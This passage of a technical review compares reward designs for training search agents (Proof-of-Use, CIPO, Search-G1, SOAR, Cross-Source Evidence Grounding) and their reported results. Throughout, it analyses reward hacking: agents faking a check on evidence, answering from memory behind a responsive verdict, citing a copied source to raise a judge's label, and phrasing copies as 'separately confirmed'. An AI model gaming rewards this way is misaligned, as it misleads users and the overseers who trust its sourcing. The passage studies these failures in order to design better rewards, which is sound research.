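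| Correct and supported, verdict doesn't respond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Wrong but supported, verdict responds | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Wrong and unsupported, verdict doesn't respond | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Correct from memory, no tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

An outcome reward would score the top two rollouts equally, while Proof-of-Use gives a higher reward to the one whose verdict depended on the page. A sham check therefore earns less than a genuine one, unlike under the Hermes bonus, at least if the agent ignores the page so completely that its verdict never changes.

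Correctness has little weight, though, because F1 contributes at most a sixth of a point. A wrong answer copied from a misleading page can therefore outscore a right one. An agent that searches, ignores the result and answers wrongly earns twice as much as one that answers correctly from memory. The equal weights thus reward tool calls much as an ungated bonus does, but adaptive mixing could reduce or remove this effect.

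### What the results show

Ma and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as DeepResearcher. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations by GPT-5 and then trained it with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the revised version, the judge marked these shares of answers correct:

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher+ | 61.7% | 67.4% |
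| Proof-of-Use | 67.2% | 78.0% |

The first version used 512 questions from each benchmark. At that sample size, the gap would be slightly under two standard errors on HotpotQA and nearly four on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the evidence for the second gap is much stronger.

The first version also compared Proof-of-Use with the original DeepResearcher on five benchmarks that Proof-of-Use had not trained on. Proof-of-Use had higher judge scores on all five, by 1.8 to 8.5 points. Its F1 scores were higher on three but slightly lower on TriviaQA (77.6 against 78.4) and Bamboogle (69.5 against 71.0).

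The comparison with DeepResearcher+ measures the combined effect of several training differences, so the rewards may not account for all of the improvement. Proof-of-Use first trained on GPT-5 demonstrations that included only attempts with three to ten steps, which could have taught the agent to use several tools before reinforcement learning began. DeepResearcher+ followed the original training method, which had no such demonstrations. Proof-of-Use also trains the model to predict the text of the passages it cites, whereas Search-R1 lost accuracy when its training included all the retrieved text.

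In another test, the agents answered biomedical questions using a specialist search tool that none of them had seen in training. Proof-of-Use scored 45.6 on BioASQ and 48.7 on PQArefEval, compared with 37.1 and 42.4 for DeepResearcher+ and 38.9 and 42.1 for the original DeepResearcher. These results are good evidence that the method helps an agent use an unfamiliar source, but weaker evidence that the third tool had harmed DeepResearcher+, which scored lower than the original on BioASQ and slightly higher on PQArefEval.

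Ma and colleagues also gave the agents an irrelevant tool. They report that Proof-of-Use remained robust and adjusted its calls to the task, while DeepResearcher kept almost the same mix of tool calls, which they interpret as a sign of rigid habits. But an agent should ignore an irrelevant tool, so keeping the same mix is not a fault in this test.

The ablations consist of training curves. Without the answer-support reward, training became unstable and collapsed in its later stages. Training with two perturbations per rollout instead of one was steadier and reached a higher level, but used more computation. Ma and colleagues infer that perturbation stops the agent from pretending to read its results. The curves show better training, which could have other causes. Repeating the "content" test on an agent trained without the perturbation reward would have checked this more directly.

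Even the Proof-of-Use agent's success on that test is less impressive than it looks, because a page containing only the word "content" is a small variation on what the agent saw in training. Its training repeatedly replaced useful text with irrelevant text and rewarded the agent for becoming less likely to answer "yes".

### A responsive verdict with an unresponsive answer

The perturbation reward scores only the verdict, so an agent can learn to recognise whether a page is relevant, give the right verdict and still answer from memory. In the bridge example, it only has to notice that a passage about baking isn't about bridges. The software never changes the year in a page that stays on topic, so it doesn't test whether the agent would change its answer to match.

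The answer-support reward covers part of this gap. Suppose the agent remembers the correct year, 1932, but the page wrongly gives 1935. If the agent answers 1932, it earns 1 for F1 and 0 for support. If it answers 1935, it earns 0 for F1 and 1 for support. The average is 0.5 either way, so the agent earns no more for correcting the page than for repeating its mistake.

In this situation the agent does have a reason to look for a second source. If it finds and cites a page that gives 1932, and the judge accepts that as full support, the total reward rises by 0.17, and the agent is rewarded for a genuine check. When the first page already agrees with the agent's memory, however, support is complete after one page, and a second adds nothing to the reward.

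The other rewards don't require a second source either. Both the citation reward and the perturbation reward are averages, so an agent with one good verdict can earn as much as an agent with five. Averaging removes the incentive to pad that LexiHorizon creates by rewarding each call, but it also means that Proof-of-Use gives no extra reward for corroboration. If the agent does cite two pages, the reward ignores whether one copied the other, the problem that Cross-Source Evidence Grounding addresses.

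Testing only one step per rollout also makes the signal noisy. Suppose a rollout has four verdicts, three that respond to the evidence with a change of 0.70 and one that doesn't respond. The software picks the unresponsive verdict only a quarter of the time. That verdict lowers the total reward by about 0.06 on average, which is the right direction, but three in four such rollouts lose nothing. Perturbing two verdicts per rollout would catch it half the time.

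The lure may even teach a bad habit, because the reward rises if the agent becomes more inclined to call a passage helpful when it looks relevant but may be false. A careful agent could call such a passage helpful because it is worth following up, without believing it. But the verdict can only be yes or no, so the agent can't express doubt.

Agents are already too ready to accept such passages. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 solved only 12 of 100 tasks when the sources included a plausible false document, and 28 when it was also told to verify retrieved evidence. Among tasks it could solve without the false document, the share on which it deferred to that document fell only from 84.0% to 69.1% with that instruction. Rewarding an agent for accepting plausible text could make this weakness worse.

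### Rewarding dependence in the reasoning itself

A reward could look past the verdict to what the agent does next. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, do this by comparing how likely the agent's next words are with and without the evidence. The method, CIPO, takes the reasoning and search query that the agent wrote after reading a result. It computes their probability once normally and once with the model's attention to that result blocked. If $a$ is this stretch of $m$ tokens, $h$ everything before the result and $E$ the result, the score is

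$$s = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\log \pi(a \mid h, E) - \log \pi(a \mid h, E\text{ hidden})\Big]$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the page visible and −0.9 with it hidden, the score is 0.4. If the page makes no difference, the score is zero. The calculation needs no judge and no extra rollout, and it added 5% to 9% to training time.

Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward, with an outcome reward and with both. They also measured how often the agent used evidence that supported the answer and how often it used irrelevant evidence:

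| Reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Dependence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

When rewarded only for dependence, the agent became more responsive to everything it read, including pages that should not have influenced it. Adding the outcome reward made it selective. Responsiveness alone is therefore not proof of verification, because an agent that changes its answer in response to any page is not checking it.

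CIPO also fits corroboration poorly. Suppose the agent already believes that the bridge opened in 1932, and a second page confirms it. The agent writes that the date is confirmed, but it might well have written the same thing with the page hidden, so the score would be near zero. Yet the check could have mattered, because a page giving 1935 might have changed the answer. Copying a long, unusual sentence from the page would score well, whether or not it mattered to the answer. The reward may therefore favour surprising evidence and quotation over confirmation.

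Rewarding dependence doesn't always increase it. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide when to intervene and when to stay silent, with a bonus when its decisions depended on its written reasoning. In one version, measured dependence was +0.126 before training and +0.080 after, which the developers consider comparable. The task involved no searching, so the result may not carry over to agents that search, but it is a reason to measure dependence after training rather than assume it from the reward.

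### Testing the answer instead of the verdict

Search-G1 comes closer to testing whether the answer depends on the retrieved text. Cheng and colleagues delete all the retrieved text from a sample of rollouts, keep the agent's reasoning, and have the model answer again to see whether its answer changes. Repeating this for every training rollout would take a lot of compute, so they train a small classifier to predict the outcome from the model's internal activations. A second classifier predicts whether the model could have answered without searching. They retrain both as the agent changes, because the predictions become much less accurate otherwise.

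A correct answer after a search earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.6. The bonus is large only if the model probably needed to search and its answer probably depends on what it found. Wrong answers earn no bonus. These conditions are stricter than those in DeepEyes and LexiHorizon, where a correct answer earned the bonus even if the tool call had contributed nothing.

The human review gives a direct measure of the effect. Reviewers read 180 correct answers from each version of the 3-billion-parameter agent:

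| Agent | Correct answers that the evidence did not support |
|---|---|
| Search-R1, adapted | 17.2% |
| Search-G1 without the reward for depending on evidence | 18.3% |
| Search-G1 | 5.0% |

This is stronger evidence than the Proof-of-Use curves because the middle row isolates the effect of the reward, and the measure doesn't involve the classifier that supplied the reward. On Natural Questions, Search-G1 also answered 45.3% of questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for the adapted Search-R1, and made 2.09 searches per question instead of 3.28.

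Search-G1 still doesn't encourage cross-checking. It subtracts 0.02 from the reward for a correct answer if the agent searched more than once. This penalty is tiny compared with the other rewards, but if every rollout in a group is correct and depends equally on the evidence, GRPO's normalisation makes it decisive. And because the test deletes all the retrieved text at once, an agent that relies entirely on its first page and ignores the second would pass.

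Proof-of-Use has the opposite limitation. It alters the evidence from a single call, which could be the confirming one, but measures only the effect on the verdict. To find out whether a second source mattered, a test would have to alter that source alone and check whether the answer or the agent's confidence in it changes.

### SOAR: matching the answer to a declared source

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, in which the agent declares where its answer came from. Each query returns both search results and facts that the same model wrote from memory in a separate context, where it could see the query but not its earlier reasoning. Before answering, the agent must name its source in one word, "internal" or "external".

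The reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for correct formatting and 0.1 if the answer matches the declared source. A text-matching rule checks for that match, so training needs no judge model. When Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge instead, average accuracy rose only from 41.6% to 41.9%.

Their main measure is the fabrication rate, the share of rollouts in which the reasoning doesn't rest on the information provided. GPT-5.6 Sol judged this for agents with 3 billion parameters, and people agreed with 197 of 200 of its decisions:

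| Agent | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 7.57% | 24.14% |
| SOAR without the source reward | 6.75% | 2.75% | 10.79% |
| SOAR | 4.05% | 1.34% | 6.92% |

SOAR was also more accurate, averaging 41.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1 and 38.6% for the strongest competing method. On the four benchmarks that require linking several facts, accuracy was 29.4% without either of SOAR's changes, 31.9% with the two sets of information, and 33.3% when the source reward was added.

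Separating the two sets of information accounts for 9.3 of the 12 points by which fabrication fell. The reward accounts for the other 2.7, although Huang and colleagues call it the primary driver of faithful reasoning. Still, the reward removed 40% of the fabrication that remained after the separation, which is a good result for a term worth only 0.1.

The larger drop is also harder to interpret. The judge was instructed to count reasoning as grounded if it depends on facts in the information block, and in SOAR that block includes what the model wrote from memory. If the judge saw the whole block, the same remembered fact could count as fabrication in Search-R1 and as grounded in SOAR. Some of the 9.3 points may therefore come from moving remembered facts into the block. The drop from 6.75% to 4.05% doesn't have this problem, since both agents used the same layout.

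SOAR's match is a weaker test of verification than a perturbation. It shows that the answer appears in the declared source, but not that the agent got it from there. If the search results and the model's memory both give 1932, the agent earns the reward whichever source it declares. A one-word declaration also can't show that two websites agreed, or that the agent searched again because they didn't.

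The source reward doesn't require a correct answer either. A wrong answer copied from the search results earns the 0.1, and in a group where every answer is wrong and well formed, this is the only reward that can differ between rollouts. Training would then favour copying some answer from the results over giving one that appears in neither set. This could reduce made-up answers without teaching the agent to choose between conflicting pages.

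SOAR seems to protect an agent from learning to ignore its sources. Huang and colleagues replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training examples, choosing questions that the model could answer from memory, where an outcome reward favours an agent that disregards what it retrieves. After this training, average accuracy fell by 3.9 points for Search-R1 and 1.9 points for SOAR, while the fabrication rate rose by 2.15 points for Search-R1 and 0.33 points for SOAR.

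## Cross-Source Evidence Grounding: rewarding independent sources

Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG) checks whether an agent's sources are independent, which Proof-of-Use does not do. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) use a judge model to trace each cited source to its evidence root, the origin of its support for the answer's main claim. Even a correct answer gets a low mark if all its sources share one root.

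### Correct answers that rest on one source

Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent Yuanbao, a Chinese search assistant. All of them had passed the service's check on the final answer. The table shows the first problem in each:

| First problem | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several sources with one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
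| Conflict between sources not mentioned | 32 | 12.5% |
| Conflict mentioned, but not which source says what | 16 | 6.3% |
| Agreeing sources misstated | 9 | 3.5% |
| Sources poorly weighed | 2 | 0.8% |
| None | 85 | 33.2% |

The most common problem was false corroboration, in which several documents appear to be independent support but share a root source. Of the 229 answers that cited at least two supporting sources, 85 (37%) had supporting sources that all shared one root. A reward that only counted sources would have scored these 85 the same as the rest.

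In 54 of the remaining answers, the agent cited independent sources but had also retrieved documents that conflicted on the main claim. It did not mention the conflict in 32 of these and handled it well throughout in only five. All 54 had passed the outcome check, so an outcome reward would give an agent no more for reporting a contradiction than for overlooking it.

The audit covers one service and mainly Chinese data, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But copying is also common in English-language news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out many matching articles. Of the 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 were agency stories, 40 were articles shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were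 syndicated pieces, and 27 were false matches, such as pages with the same login text. Every pair came from two different outlets, so citing both articles in any pair would earn the Hermes bonus for citing two domains.

### What counts as an independent source

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a strict definition for agents with a long-term memory. If $R(u)$ and $R(v)$ are the sets of recognised roots behind documents $u$ and $v$, the two are independent only if

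$$R(u) \neq \varnothing, \quad R(v) \neq \varnothing, \quad R(u) \cap R(v) = \varnothing$$

Each document needs at least one recognised root, and no two documents can share a root. Under this rule, two articles based on the same press release are not independent, even if one reporter also interviewed an engineer.

CSEG's rule is looser because it requires only that the cited sources have at least two roots between them. The article with the interview could count as a second source if the reporter used the interview to verify the claim. The judge's instructions treat reposts, paraphrases, several channels of one organisation and several queries to one dataset as sharing a root. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as different roots, and so do two reporters who each gathered their own information about the same event. An article that only summarises other outlets doesn't add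 a root.

Copies matter because they can make an agent far too confident. In Bara (2026), *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a language model wrote reports on synthetic documents, and a formula combined the reports into an estimate with a margin of error. With one report, that margin contained the true value 94% of the time. This fell to 26% when the formula treated 32 reports from the same root as independent.

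### Six checks in a fixed order

The CSEG judge works through up to six layers and stops at the first failure. The number of the failed layer becomes the answer's label, and an answer that passes every layer it reaches gets the label 7.

| Layer | What the answer must do to pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a retrieved document that exists and is on topic |
| 2 | Use at least two supporting sources |
| 3 | Cite sources with at least two evidence roots |
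| 4 | Acknowledge any substantive conflict between the retrieved sources |
| 5, if the sources agree | Preserve their limits and qualifications |
| 5, if they conflict | State which source supports which position |
| 6, only if they conflict | Weigh the sources by qualities such as authority and date, or admit that the evidence can't settle the matter |

An answer based on agreeing sources is finished after layer 5. Layer 3 covers only the sources the agent cited, while layer 4 covers everything it retrieved, so an agent can't avoid layer 4 by leaving a contradictory page out of its citations. The audit stops checking an answer at its first failure, so the 85 answers that failed layer 3 never reached layer 4. The audit may therefore understate how often the assistant ignored conflicts.

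Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with four attempts that give the same correct answer on different evidence. A similar set for the bridge that opened in 1932 might look like this:

| Evidence for the answer "1932" | Outcome reward | Two-domain bonus | CSEG label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 1 | No | 1 |
| Two newspapers that printed the same agency report | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| City records and a reporter who attended the opening | 1 | Yes | 7 |
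| The same two sources, but the agent ignores a retrieved page that gives 1935 | 1 | Yes | 4 |

A bonus for two tool calls wouldn't meet layer 1, because it doesn't examine the answer. The two-domain bonus roughly matches layer 2 but lacks layer 1's check that the cited documents exist and are relevant. Fathom-Search's requirement of a new web address also doesn't meet layer 3. Zhao and colleagues report that when they defined layer 3 by website instead of evidence root, almost every answer passed.

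Layer 6 gives full credit to an answer that honestly admits the evidence is insufficient, provided it names what is missing. But VeriCUA's reward gives an unresolved verdict the lowest possible score.

### Building a test for the judge

A judge can serve as a training reward only if it is accurate and uses little enough compute to run on every rollout. To test candidate judges, Zhao and colleagues built CSEG-Bench, a set of 1,160 answers with known labels. Ordinary answers seldom reach the tree's last layers, so the team constructed examples for nine paths through it. They started with real questions and the documents retrieved for them, then rewrote each answer to fail at a chosen layer or pass them all. If a path needed a copy or a conflict that the documents didn't contain, they inserted artificial documents.

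Inserted documents can reveal the label. In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and short length detected 90.5% of them with no false alarms, so a judge could have learned to recognise them without tracing any evidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore matched the inserted documents to the style of those around them, put them in random positions and added the same number, usually two, to every example. After these changes, the rule detected none of the inserted documents.

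They constructed 1,856 examples for the benchmark and kept an example only if independent judge models reproduced its whole sequence of verdicts and human experts approved it. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes the hardest cases, so benchmark scores may overstate how well a judge would do on ordinary answers.

### Training the judge

The main judge began as Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, it labeled 38.3% of the benchmark answers correctly. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a larger model's explanations, keeping only those that reached the correct verdict, which raised its accuracy to 54.7%. They then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts on individual layers, and accuracy reached 83.9%. Only one of 22 untrained configurations did better: GLM-5.3-Flash scored 86.6%, but it has 80 times as many parameters and used 6.4 times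 as many tokens.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the constructed examples with the same number of examples from ordinary answers and trained with GRPO alone, accuracy was 12.6 points lower. The ordinary answers supplied only 72 training examples of how to attribute conflicting claims, compared with about 976 in the constructed set.

On the independence layer, the 4-billion-parameter judge had a macro F1 of 0.888 and an 8-billion-parameter version had 0.897, measured on the 1,003 examples that should reach layer 3. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for passes and failures, so a judge can't score well by passing everything. The smaller judge scored lowest, at 0.709, on deciding whether an answer kept the caveats of agreeing sources.

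### Training an agent on the judge's labels

Zhao and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge as the only reward for training Qwen3-8B to write answers. For an answer with label $y$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{y - 1}{6}$$

A label of 1 gives a reward of 0, a 3 gives 0.33 and a 7 gives 1. The reward has no term for correctness. Retrieval was also frozen, so the model received a question with a fixed set of search results and wrote only the final answer.

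After 200 training steps, a different and stronger judge model labelled answers from the original and trained versions to the same 512 questions:

| Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no valid citation | 36.3% | 3.9% |
| 2: one source | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| 3: one evidence root | 24.0% | 33.6% |
| 4: conflict missed | 12.3% | 21.5% |
| 5: poor aggregation or attribution | 10.4% | 24.0% |
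| 6: poor weighing of sources | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 7: passed every layer | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mean label | 2.83 | 4.19 |

The share of answers labeled 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Training with a less accurate judge also helped, but the share was about ten percentage points lower, which suggests the judge's quality matters. Because a separate model assigned the final labels, the improvement can't come only from quirks of the judge used in training.

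Most of the rise in the mean label came from more answers citing two supporting sources. Among answers that did so, the mean label rose only from 4.16 to 4.34. If those answers had become more common but kept their original mix of labels, the overall mean would still have risen to about 4.02. These two groups of answers cover different questions, so this estimate is rough.

A missing citation may be a poor indicator of how a model used its evidence. In a related test, Qwen3-4B included a citation in only 12 of 256 answers, although its reasoning discussed the documents by number in 133 cases. If the model learned to print the citation marker, such answers would receive a higher label even if it checked them in the same way as before.

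Zhao and colleagues argue that the gain goes beyond citation format, and the labels partly support this claim. Among answers with at least two supporting sources, the share with only one root fell from 43% to 35%. But false corroboration rose from 24.0% to 33.6% of all answers, because many more answers cited several sources.

### A reward for citing the copy

The reward encourages some of this. Suppose all the documents that support an answer carry the same agency report. An answer that cites one of them gets label 2 and a reward of 0.17, while one that cites two gets label 3 and a reward of 0.33, although the second document adds no independent support.

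If four of the eight rollouts in a group cite one copy and the other four cite two, the first four get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. Training therefore favours adding the second copy, much as the Hermes bonus favours adding a second link. Label 2 became much rarer during training and label 3 more common, which is consistent with this incentive, though other changes could have produced the same shift.

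The label also ignores whether an answer discloses that its sources share a root. An answer that cites two newspapers and explains that both used the same agency report gets a 3, and so does one that presents them as separate confirmations. A designer could stop rewarding agents for citing a copy by giving labels 2 and 3 the same reward. Extra credit for disclosing the shared root would encourage honesty, but on its own it would still let an agent earn more by citing a second copy without disclosing it than by citing only one source.

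### The honest ceiling

When all the support in the search results traces back to one source, a truthful answer can earn at most label 3. This limit provides a test for reward hacking. If the trained model often gets a label above 3 on such questions, either the judge is making mistakes or the model has learned to make copies look independent. For example, the model might write that two newspapers "separately confirmed" the date, and the judge might accept the claim.

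Zhao and colleagues describe this test, which uses the judge's own list of evidence roots, but they don't report how often the trained model exceeded the ceiling. The share of all answers with labels above 3 rose from 31.4% to 61.7%. We can't tell how much of that rise was legitimate without knowing how many of the 512 questions had evidence from only one root.

The missing figure matters because GRPO can magnify rare mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of one-root answers at layer 3, and its mistakes are independent. Then 34% of groups of eight such answers would contain at least one mistake. If the judge correctly gives seven answers label 3 and wrongly gives one label 4, the misjudged answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Training would then make any wording that made the mistake more likely more common.

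Comparing the trained model with the original would help separate the two causes. Random judge errors should produce results above the ceiling about equally often for both models, while learned false corroboration should make such results more common after training.

### Recognising a reworded copy

Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports' text can always distinguish copying from independent confirmation, because both can produce the same words. If two articles say a bridge opened in 1932, their reporters might have copied the same press release or checked separate records.

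Similar wording can also mislead a judge. In one of Bara's experiments, a program grouped similar reports to estimate how many sources they came from. Changing how the reports presented the evidence shifted its average estimate by 1.43 groups, while quadrupling the true number of sources shifted it by only 0.04.

The CSEG judge sees each document's site, web address and date as well as its text. Its instructions list signs of copying, such as near-identical wording, the same specific figures or a credit to a news agency. These signs should help it catch many ordinary reprints, but it may miss articles that a language model has rewritten. Metales and colleagues tested a detector based on overlapping phrases, which caught 92% of edited reprints but none of the rewrites by three language models, 200 from each.

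They had more success checking whether a later article named any new people, places or organisations. This test separated nearly all the machine rewrites from independent reports of the same event, but it identified only 17% of real articles derived from a shared source. A judge that understands the text might do better than either test. Zhao and colleagues report only one score for the whole independence layer, so its accuracy on rewritten copies is unknown.

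Asking a model directly where evidence comes from does seem to help. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical claims with two further papers, one from a trial already in the evidence and one from a new trial. When asked which paper was independent, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three claims. When it had to combine the evidence, it counted the paper from the old trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each claim. For two later claims, telling it to group papers by trial reduced this error from four in five attempts to none. CSEG's judge answers the direct question, which is a good design, but the agent that writes the answer must still combine the evidence.

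Some models give little weight to where reports came from, even when they are told. Metales and colleagues showed several models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical copies from different outlets. Phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 21% of the claims with one report and 90% with three. A note explaining that all three came from one story lowered this only to 82%, but the same note lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 76% to zero. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also finds that models prefer repeated information even when the repetition adds no new source, and that warning them reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

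### When a shared root still adds evidence

Layer 3 treats independence as a yes-or-no question, but a second report from the same source can add some information. If two reporters attend the same briefing, the second report helps catch the first reporter's mistakes, though not the speaker's.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate the value of such reports in a simple model, where each report is right 65% of the time. They vary the correlation between whether one report from a source is right and whether another is:

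| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The extra reports add nothing only in the last row. Shao and colleagues also told models to count each source once. When the reports had independent errors, this instruction made the estimates of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate because it discarded useful evidence. CSEG avoids part of this problem by treating separate first-hand reporting as a different root. But if the judge finds only one root, it gives label 3 both to an exact copy and to a second report that could have caught an error.

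### If the agent could search for the second source

Because retrieval was frozen, the model learned to present evidence it already had. It never had to decide whether to look for a second source, so the experiment can't show whether the reward would produce genuine verification.

In principle, the reward gives an agent a strong reason to search. If its current evidence has one root, finding and citing an independent source raises the label from 3 to at least 4 and the reward by at least 0.17, while citing another copy of the same evidence adds nothing. A second independent source raised the reward for accurate confidence by only 0.021, so a small penalty per call would be much less likely to cancel CSEG's incentive than that one.

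The same agent might also learn when to stop searching. Among the audited answers that passed layer 3, CSEG's reward would average 0.96 when the retrieved sources agreed and 0.60 when they conflicted. An agent that handled conflicts as badly as Tencent's assistant would therefore earn the most reward by stopping once two sources agreed, before it found one that disagreed. Training could narrow this gap by improving how the agent handles conflicts, since a well-handled conflict also earns the full reward. But in the training experiment, the share of answers with label 7 among those that passed layer 4 barely changed, from 26% before training to 24% after.

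### Independent sources and true answers

Zhao and colleagues did not measure how training affected the accuracy of the answers. The judge checks an answer only against the retrieved documents, so a false answer can get a 7 if two independent sources contain the same mistake, while a correct answer based on one reliable source gets a 2. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using CSEG alongside an outcome check.

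Metales and colleagues provide some evidence that treating copies as one source can improve accuracy. They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles, then asked models which claims to accept. In one condition the models saw all the reports, and in another they saw one report from each group of detected copies. The second condition greatly reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted:

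| How the false claim spread | Accepted with one report per group |
|---|---|
| Copies | 9% |
| Rewritten copies | 14% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 34% |

When phi4 saw every report, it had accepted between 57% and 67% of false claims. The filter also reduced the share of true claims it accepted, by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, showed a similar drop in false claims accepted, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. A reward that requires two independent sources could likewise make a search agent doubt facts that only one reliable source reports.

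This filter removes copies before the model reads them, so the result doesn't show that a reward would teach an agent to discount copies on its own. The filter also doesn't catch sources that agree on a falsehood without copying each other, and those sources could pass CSEG's independence layer too.
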